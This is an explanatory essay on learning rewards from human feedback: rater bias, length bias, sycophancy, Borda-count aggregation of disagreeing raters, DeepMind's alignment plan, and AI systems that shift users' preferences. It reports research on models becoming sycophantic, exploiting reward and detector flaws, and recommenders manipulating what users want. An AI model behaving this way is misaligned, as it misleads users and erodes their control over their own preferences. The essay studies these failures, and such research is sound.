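| Instruction | Everything the person could have said | Behaviour that fits this instruction is better than behaviour that fits the others |
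| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | Praise favours what the robot did, and punishment favours what the person had expected |

The developer has to specify the options and a rule that links each one to the robot's behaviour. The probability of choosing option c is then:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / the sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options

Here r is the reward of the behaviour that an option represents. With two options, this is the sigmoid formula for comparisons. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, and assuming as little as possible about everything else. The formula therefore does not account for errors that lean in one direction.

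A robot can avoid some misreadings by considering what else a person might have said. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still, but it can infer that the person doesn't want this, because they would have said so if they did. Similarly, people tend to praise or punish a robot based on how well it did compared with their expectations, so it is a mistake to treat praise as an absolute score.

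Other types of feedback can also introduce new errors, since a developer may guess wrongly which options a person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model of people could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Combining types of feedback only partly solves the problem. Their method multiplies the probabilities together, which assumes that a person's errors in one type are independent of their errors in another. Someone who underestimates a risk may do so both when demonstrating a task and when comparing two attempts at it.

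### Learning the bias from data

If nobody can list every human bias, perhaps an AI system can learn the biases along with people's goals. Rohin Shah, Gundotra and colleagues at Berkeley tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Shah later led DeepMind's plan.

Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that assumed the student cared too much about short-term pleasure might infer that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

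Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the team had to assume something. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They then added one of two further assumptions, and each led to its own method:

- **The goals are known for some tasks.** A neural network learns how the person turns known goals into actions on 7,000 tasks. The system then keeps the network fixed and searches for the goals that best explain the person's actions on 1,000 other tasks.
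- **The person is close to rational.** The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner. The system then adjusts the network and its guesses about the goals together until they fit the person's actions.

The researchers simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people planned in one of six ways, with or without random errors, making twelve types in all. One way of planning was perfect, while others included putting too much weight on the near future and misjudging how often moves would go wrong. The researchers inferred the rewards from each simulated person's behaviour, planned perfectly for those inferred rewards, and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

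| Method | Average over all twelve (%) | Perfect planner without random errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0 | 87.3 |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Learn the bias, with some goals known | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Learn the bias, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Learn the bias, without that starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assume a near-perfect planner, with exact calculation | 71.9 | 98.1 |

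Learning the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption. It helped most with people who both made random errors and overvalued immediate rewards. With some goals known, the system earned over 98 per cent of the maximum reward for these people, compared with 74 to 77 per cent when it assumed Boltzmann rationality.

The fifth row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the system learned the behaviour well but attributed it to the wrong goals. Without the assumption that people are close to rational, it recovered almost none of the reward. Yet when the team moved the walls of the grid, it predicted 72 per cent of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner.

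The gains were limited because the neural network was only an approximate planner. An exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning earned 96 per cent or more for five of the six people who made no random errors, even though four of those five had biases. The researchers concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact method fell below 10 per cent for two of the people who made random errors. But the biases were simulated, the tasks were tiny, and each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

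A known bias can even help an observer learn what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger. An observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from the optimist than from the rational person, but one who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality loses this advantage and may do much worse.

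### How accurate the model of the rater has to be

No model of people will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward, but that under some assumptions the reward error stays small too.

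A tiny error in the model of a person's behavior can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person sets a slider between 0 and 1, and an unknown number θ describes which end they like. The person chooses 0.9, so the assumed model infers a high θ. But suppose that people with a θ below 0.001 are strongly drawn to a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they behave almost exactly as the assumed model predicts, yet a choice of precisely 0.9 probably came from one of these people, whose θ is almost zero. Theorem 2 shows that for any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, there is a possible person who is almost indistinguishable from the model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value.

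The construction depends on the fixation falling exactly on the action that the developer happened to observe, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Their positive result, Theorem 3, rules out such cases by assuming that choices respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then:

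average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The constant c measures how sharply the person's behaviour identifies the reward. The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Cutting this error to a quarter halves the guaranteed limit on how far the inferred reward can be from the true one.

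Hong and colleagues checked this in simulations of short-sighted people, people who overestimated their control, and people who were still learning a task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, its estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the test covered one game with one unknown number to estimate, and the "real" player in the analysis was a program trained to imitate all ten people.

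The theorem also limits only the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues do not promise good behaviour, because in some environments a small error can lead to a large loss. In the length example, cutting the bias to a tenth would cut the reward model's error to a tenth, but a policy that could pad its answers without lowering their quality would still pad them as much as it could.

### Length bias in language models

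Length bias is common in real feedback. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the answers people choose in preference datasets are disproportionately long, and length is a major influence on votes in large public chatbot comparisons. However, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) cautions that people often have good reason to favour longer answers, because they want explanations and evidence. Some users explicitly ask for more detail.

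This is an everyday example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and the usual way to address it is to use a standard from outside the ratings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be long or short, so length alone should not change the reward when correctness stays the same. By this test, an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best recent ones had overcorrected and penalised them.

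Correcting a bias can make a reward model less accurate in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between reward and length. Both made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Correcting one bias can also redirect training towards another. If a reward model relies on several superficial features that correlate with quality, a policy that can no longer raise its reward by padding answers may learn to flatter the user instead.

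### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces sycophancy from raters' choices to the trained model.

Training against a reward model can make sycophancy worse or better, depending on whether the reward model scores agreement or correction higher. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correction. Developers usually train the model to raise its score while staying close to the original model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of agreement by e^k, where k is the strength of training. Agreement rises from 20 to 40 per cent when k is 1, and to 83 per cent when k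 is 3. If corrections scored one point higher instead, training with k at 1 would cut agreement to 8 per cent.

When the raters' choices fit the usual formula, the lean toward agreement comes directly from those choices. Shapira and colleagues measure it by taking the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over pairs of such answers. Suppose raters choose each of nine agreeing answers over a correction 60 per cent of the time, but choose the tenth only 1 per cent of the time. The average log-odds are slightly negative, even though they prefer agreement in most pairs, because the one rejection is so strong. Very light training would then make agreement a little rarer, while stronger training would make it more common because it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

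Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes make sycophancy worse when users rate answers to their own questions, but they did not test this.

The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added signs that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the rest. This supports the claim that training moves a model towards the answers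 the reward model scores highly. It is weaker evidence that raters favour agreement, since a reward model may also give agreeing answers higher scores because it does not reliably score true answers above false ones.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would keep agreement at 20 per cent. But the system needs a reliable way to detect when an answer does this, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

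### Giving less weight to biased choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, offer a more general correction. They have an AI judge estimate the probability D that a bias influenced a rater's choice, and then give each comparison its own β:

β = σ(k × (t − D))

Here t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With t at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice that the judge rates 20 per cent likely to be biased gets a β of 0.95, and one rated 80 per cent likely gets 0.05. Three choices rated at 80 per cent then have less influence on the reward model than one rated at 20 per cent.

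They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias, with simulated raters who favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained in the usual way gave the correct answer about 1.8 per cent of the time, far less often than the raters had chosen it, so training had amplified the raters' bias. With the adjusted β, the model was correct 67.6 per cent of the time, up from 42.4 per cent before either kind of training.

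The method depends heavily on how well the judge can identify biased answers. When the judge identified the biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. When it did little better than guessing, accuracy improved by at most one point. The researchers also used the questions' known correct answers to tune the method. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

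Checking whether raters agree with one another would not replace the judge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias. They would then agree on the wrong answer, and their choices would look like good data.

### What DeepMind accepts

In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues list several human biases that psychologists have documented, such as favouring whatever comes first or last, agreeing by default, avoiding risk and giving too much weight to the near future. They think these probably affect raters too, and that new biases may matter as rating gets harder.

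They give two possible reasons for length bias. Raters may reward informative answers, and the reward model may wrongly learn to reward length instead. Or raters may prefer longer answers, especially when they are tired or cannot judge the content. Only the second explanation involves an error by raters. For sycophancy, they suggest that people favour answers that match their own views, which is also one of Shapira and colleagues' explanations.

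The plan offers two remedies for bias. One is to avoid situations where it is extreme. The other is to correct for it by "inverting" a model of human behaviour, which means working backwards from a biased judgement to what the person really values. Shah and colleagues cite the 2019 Berkeley paper for the idea of learning such a model and call this approach "ambitious", which seems fair because the paper's tests used simulated people on small grids.

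Google DeepMind's researchers almost completely accept the diagnosis. They write that bias "is an issue for all oversight methods", including debate, the method they favour. Shapira and colleagues mention debate as one of several alternatives that might avoid inheriting raters' biases, but in DeepMind's version a person may still judge the debate. AI help could also add another bias if people rely on it too much.

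Google DeepMind would correct for raters' bias only if it proved a problem in practice, and its research priorities for amplified oversight include no work on how to correct for it.

The condition concerns the simpler questions that would remain for people once AI systems had broken down the hard ones. Length bias and sycophancy are already problems in practice, but they appear when people rate whole answers, and in a debate the opposing AI system could point out that an answer is padded or flattering. Hong and colleagues' positive result also gives some reason to expect that modest biases will often do only modest harm.

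People can be biased even on simple questions, however. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An opponent in a debate might explain the mistake, but it would take experiments to find out whether judges would listen.

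Developers who wait for a problem to appear also assume that someone will notice it. A consistent bias may go unnoticed because it can fit the usual formula perfectly, and raters who share it will agree with one another. Developers can find such a bias by testing people on questions with known answers, but they need amplified oversight most on questions without them. To apply the test results to those questions, they would have to assume that people make the same errors on both kinds, much as the 2019 study assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks.

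## When raters disagree with one another

Raters can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The developer trains the chatbot on users' choices, so it learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

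The reward model in this example receives the question and the answers but not the user's income. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such a factor hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can also include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a single rater's momentary errors. The reward model must still give each answer one score, so it has to combine the conflicting choices.

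### A voting rule inside the reward model

The rule it uses is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. In an election, it gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, the Borda count of option a is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another option:

BC(a) = the average over all options b of P(a preferred to b)

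Theorem 3.1 shows that the reward model's scores rank options in exactly the order of their Borda counts if the developer has unlimited comparisons, compares every pair equally often and lets the model assign any score to any option.

The proof looks at where training stops. The reward model predicts that a beats b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score. If a wins more often overall than predicted, raising its score improves the predictions, and if it wins less often, lowering its score does. Training therefore settles only when, for every option:

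the average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = BC(a)

The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

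Suppose 60 per cent of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. On average, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 4. If the raters almost never make errors, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher score, so training favours A even though B is worth much more on average.

Less careful raters would produce a better result here. With β at 1, the majority picks A only 73 per cent of the time because it cares little, while the minority picks B almost every time. A then wins 44 per cent of comparisons, so training favours B. Once β exceeds about 1.6, A wins most comparisons again. Raters' errors reveal how strongly they feel, but only up to a point, since a minority that valued B at 100 would make almost the same choices as one that valued it at 10.

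Disagreement is sometimes harmless. Theorem 3.2 shows that the Borda count and average value rank options in the same order if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. The assumption about distributions fails in the Pell Grant example because the grant matters far more to some people than to others.

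If raters make no errors, no algorithm can always recover the average value they place on each option from their comparisons. Suppose half of the raters value B at 3 more than A and the other half value it at 1 less, so B is better by 1 on average. If the first half instead value B at 1 more and the other half at 3 less, A is better by 1 on average. Half of the raters choose B and half choose A in both cases, so the comparison data are identical.

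Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower average value when raters do make errors. They put everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1. With β at 10 and one comparison per person, every training method has some population for which it achieves only about a fifth of the best possible average. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. It can become far worse under the usual requirement that the policy stay close to the original model. These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence about a typical group of raters.

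### Why average value is contestable too

Training a reward model to learn average value requires comparing how much an option matters to different people, which their choices can't establish. The average in the example counts 10 for one person as ten times as important as 1 for another. If each person's values ran from 0 to 1 instead, A would average 0.6 and B 0.4, and the majority's preferred option would win.

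An average also gives the most influence to the people who feel most strongly. That helps the poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to extreme preferences could be dangerous. A few users who strongly want a chatbot to insult some group could outweigh many who mildly object. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should put non-negotiable limits first and admit that these rule out many real preferences.

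The Borda count also has some merit because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Critics reply that widely acceptable answers tend to be bland.

### Near-copies and false votes

Adding a third option can also change how the Borda count ranks the first two. Suppose the raters who split 60 to 40 between A and B also compare B′, a slightly worse-worded copy of B. Everyone prefers B to B′. The table shows how often each answer wins.

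| | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so a reward model's scores can depend on how many versions of each answer happened to be in the sample.

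If A's supporters all lied and said they preferred B′ to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. Paid raters may not care enough to lie, but people who depend on a product might.

Many developers collect several opinions on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which also changes the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the table, A comes first because it wins both of its contests. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair.

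### When some raters want helpful answers and others want harmless ones

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless. In the original data, a reward model could predict from the prompt which instruction applied, because the harmlessness raters mostly saw prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

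They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
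|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using a low score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the researchers' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In the simplest version, the reward model learns a mean μ and a spread s for each answer, and predicts:

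P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function much like σ. If raters disagree about an answer for reasons that don't appear in its text, a larger spread fits their choices better. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 3 and a spread of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5. At the first percentile of each distribution, the harmful answer scores about −1.7 and the refusal about 0.8, so a developer who trains on the first percentile favours the refusal even though its mean is lower.

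The standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 47 of the 187 pairs. When the researchers judged each answer by the first percentile of its predicted scores, the version in the table, which spreads probability over ten possible scores, preferred the harmful answer in 25 pairs, and the mean-and-spread version did so in 38. Both versions did worse than the standard model when the researchers used average scores, so the improvement came from using the more cautious first-percentile score.

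Developers can also use the spread to detect conflicting labels. In the mean-and-spread version, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone and 77 per cent with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53 per cent with both kinds.

The experiment is good evidence that mixing two standards can make a reward model prefer harmful answers. But the researchers created much of the conflict themselves, and they scored existing answers without training a chatbot. Using the low end of the range also gives people who strongly object something close to a veto, so it is a decision about whose view counts. This method would not settle the choice between A and B, since each is worth 0 to a large share of raters.

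### Choosing the rule openly

If training always applies some voting rule, developers could at least choose it deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, make this case. Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, is a co-author. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, and the paper uses 23 voters to show how much the rule matters:

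| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count picks C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C for having the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here because most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A over B, so B wins.

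Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows why no rule is perfect for three or more options. A rule that produces a consistent ranking from any set of preferences, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks two options without regard to any others must always copy one person's ranking. The Borda count doesn't meet the last condition, which is why adding B′ could reverse the order of A and B.

Conitzer and colleagues propose having a jury rank several answers to each prompt. The developer would combine the rankings by an explicit rule and train the reward model on the result. Another option is to predict how different people would rate an answer, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of everyone the system affects. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a way to predict a new person's ratings from a handful of comparisons. The reward model learns a few basic scoring functions,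 and the comparisons are used to estimate how much weight that person gives to each.

Some newer methods avoid giving each answer a single score. Nash learning treats training as a contest between two policies to produce the answer raters prefer, and looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that this method has the best possible worst-case guarantee, about a fifth of the best average when β is 10. But Nash learning would still choose A in the 60–40 example, because A wins most comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning a policy with groups in proportion to their size, which would suggest giving answer A about 60 per cent of the time. That seems better suited to questions of taste than to requests for help with a crime.

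### DeepMind leaves the choice to designers

DeepMind's plan assumes that somebody has already chosen how the AI should behave. "Designers have a policy in mind for how the AI should behave", Shah and colleagues write, and technical alignment means training the AI system to follow it. "Policy" here means a standard of conduct, not the system being trained. In their example, the AI treats all users with equal courtesy, doesn't preach or flatter, and follows instructions unless they conflict with another part of the standard.

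A rater can then judge which answer fits the standard better, regardless of personal preference. This removes a lot of hidden context. The college chatbot's developer could require it to mention the Pell Grant to anyone who might qualify, and the majority's wish to skip the subject would no longer determine whether it does. The developer could also specify in the standard when avoiding harm takes priority over being helpful. Where the standard is clear, a disagreement means that at least one rater has misapplied it, and the developer can correct the error. Informed oversight also needs a standard, because overseers can't judge an output "correctly" without one.

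Whoever writes the standard has to settle the disagreement over values. Shah and colleagues define misalignment by the developer's intent, so a chatbot that hid the grant because its developer wanted it to would not be misaligned. They class most failures to align many AI systems with many people as structural risks, which they leave out of scope. They do see a benefit for governance, since methods that can train a model towards any target would let regulators hold models to loosely worded standards.

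Conitzer and colleagues raise the same problem for constitutional AI, in which an AI system gives feedback based on written principles. Someone still has to decide who contributes to the principles and how to combine their views. A written standard has one advantage over a voting rule implicit in a reward model, because people can read it and object if the company publishes it.

Raters also have to interpret the standard. One may find a blunt answer rude, while another may like that it avoids flattery. If the developer pools their choices, the Borda result also applies to these different readings of the standard.

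Shah and colleagues recognise the problem of conflicting values but put it out of scope. Their plan does not mention the Borda result or cite Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper. A developer who chooses the AI system's target has less reason to worry about how a reward model combines raters' own wishes. But if the target is helpfulness, it still depends on what people find helpful, and they will disagree about that too.

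## When the AI changes what people want

Finally, the guarantee assumes that what the rater wants stays fixed. People often change their minds, and a developer could handle that by collecting new comparisons occasionally. Changes caused by the AI system are a harder problem, because a system trained to satisfy people can raise its score either by giving them what they want or by getting them to want something easier to provide.

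### Recommenders that make users easier to please

Recommender systems choose the videos, posts or products that a website shows each user. A simple recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period, and a system trained this way can sometimes get more engagement overall by using a few recommendations to change the user's tastes.

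Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Stuart Russell, simulated how a recommender can change what users want in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Each simulated user's preferences were represented as a direction, like a compass bearing, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences lay in two other ranges chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users drifted towards preferences that they expected the recommender to serve well, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their tastes.

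The researchers scored each recommender by how much users valued the items they chose. They did this three times, using the preferences users held at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
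| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, from items its users would originally have found worthless. It had shifted the preferences of nearly all its users into one region. The short-term recommender did the same to a lesser degree, even though it didn't plan ahead.

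The recommender in the last row was trained on all three scores at once, so its success on the last two is unsurprising. The drop in engagement is more informative. Engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the long-term recommender, a drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight, but only about 8 per cent lower than with the short-term one.

To forecast how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before its release, the researchers trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. A penalised recommender trained only on these forecasts did almost as well with simulated users as one trained directly on those users. The forecasts depend on an assumption the developer has to make about how preferences lead to clicks.

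The researchers designed the simulation to reward shifting what users want, so the result is not evidence that real recommenders manipulate anyone. They write that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice. Their penalty also applies to any departure from a few "safe" patterns, so a service that got someone interested in opera would receive the same kind of penalty as one that got them hooked on outrage.

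### A model in which preferences can move

To do better, a developer needs a rule for which changes in what people want are acceptable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The usual model of reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a single reward function. The 2024 paper adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function:

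R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the value that a person in state θ places on action a, which takes the world from s to s′. The AI's actions can change θ as well as s. The researchers call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It can represent a person's views about times when they will think differently. For example, someone might ask an assistant to refuse all their future requests for fast food.

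A policy influences a person if it changes how θ is likely to develop compared with an AI that does nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under that objective influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so the system need not intend the influence.

Suppose a video service has ten steps with someone who likes documentaries. If it leaves their tastes alone, they value each step at 1, for a total of 10. It could instead turn them into a fan of celebrity gossip. They dislike the first step, which costs 1, but then value each of the other nine at 3:

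−1 + 9 × 3 = 26

Each step of gossip is worth −1 by the user's original preferences, for a total of −10. If each step is scored by the user's preferences at the time, shifting those preferences scores 26 and leaving them alone scores 10. If the original preferences are used throughout, shifting them scores −10 and leaving them alone still scores 10. Asking whether the user is satisfied can't settle which option is better, because they end up satisfied either way.

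If each step is scored by the preferences the person has at that step, shifting those preferences scores 3n − 4 over n steps and leaving them alone scores n, so shifting scores higher once there are at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with one possible, irreversible change of preferences. If the AI can satisfy the person better on average after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to cause the change.

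The total of 26 doesn't show that the gossip fan really is better off, because it adds the old self's −1 to the new self's 27 as if both used the same scale. If a point for the gossip fan is worth only a fifth of a point for the documentary lover, shifting is worth 4.4 and leaving is the better choice. Comparing two selves raises the same difficulty as comparing two raters. Letting the earlier self object more strongly wouldn't help, since the later self could then do the same.

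### Eight notions of alignment

The 2024 paper compares eight rules for deciding whose preferences count. Applying all eight to the video service requires three more assumptions: the gossip fan values all ten steps of gossip at 3, values documentaries at 0, and would not have existed without the service's influence.

| Notion | Preferences that judge each step | Leaving | Shifting | Better choice |
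|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at that step | 10 | 26 | Shift |
| Final reward | Those they hold at the end | 10 | 30 | Shift |
| Initial reward | Those they held at the start | 10 | −10 | Leave |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have held without the AI | 10 | −10 | Leave |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those they hold at that step, but the AI must not alter how preferences develop | 10 | Forbidden | Leave |
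| Myopic reward | Those they hold now, counting one step only | 1 | −1 | Leave |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | 10 or 0 | −10 or 30 | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | 10 and 0 | −10 and 30 | Leave |

Common training methods resemble the notions that favour shifting what people want. A recommender that maximises clicks over time scores each click by the user's preferences at that moment, which is real-time reward. RLHF is closer to final reward, because a rater judges an answer after reading all of it. If the answer flattered or persuaded the rater along the way, the rating reflects the rater's changed view. Final reward is the more permissive of the two. In the example, it omits even the user's dislike of the first step, because the user has become a gossip fan and looks back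 on that step fondly. These matches are loose. Carroll and colleagues need several simplifying assumptions to draw them, and real feedback mixes many people in many states of mind.

Five of the notions would leave the documentary lover alone, which makes them look safe. Other examples bring out their faults.

Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want to if he came to believe them. Initial reward, which judges the AI by the preferences Bob starts with, protects him if the developer measures those preferences before he becomes a believer. If the developer measures them afterward, the best policy keeps him a believer and draws him back in if he loses interest by chance. Measuring again later may not help, because the AI will have kept Bob a believer and he will say he wants to stay one.

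In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An AI optimizing initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. An AI optimizing natural shifts reward does the same, because without the AI he would have gone on longing to be a poet. So an AI whose objective ignores any change in preferences can still cause such a change, and leave the person miserable by their own later judgement.

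A system trained with myopic reward has no incentive to change someone now in order to please them later, but it also ignores delayed harm. It will show a reader clickbait they enjoy now, even if that clickbait later makes them dislike the whole service.

Constrained real-time reward avoids all these outcomes by forbidding the AI from influencing what people want, but this leaves the AI able to do very little. In all five of the paper's main worked examples, the best policy it allows is to do nothing. A tutor or therapy chatbot would be useless under this constraint, since people use them in order to change.

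ParetoUD, which the researchers devised, allows influence that every possible self would welcome. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. In symbols, a policy π must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for any self without making another worse off. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher each prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either. Such agreement is rare. One possible self who objects is enough to block a policy, and in four of the five examples ParetoUD also recommends doing nothing.

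That leaves privileged reward, which works well if somebody picks the right preferences. The researchers argue that no formula can pick them, and compare Bob with Diana to show why. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to keep nudging her when she is tired. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let an AI convert Bob. Yet the two cases have the same mathematical structure, including the rewards, so a rule based only on the mathematics must treat them alike.

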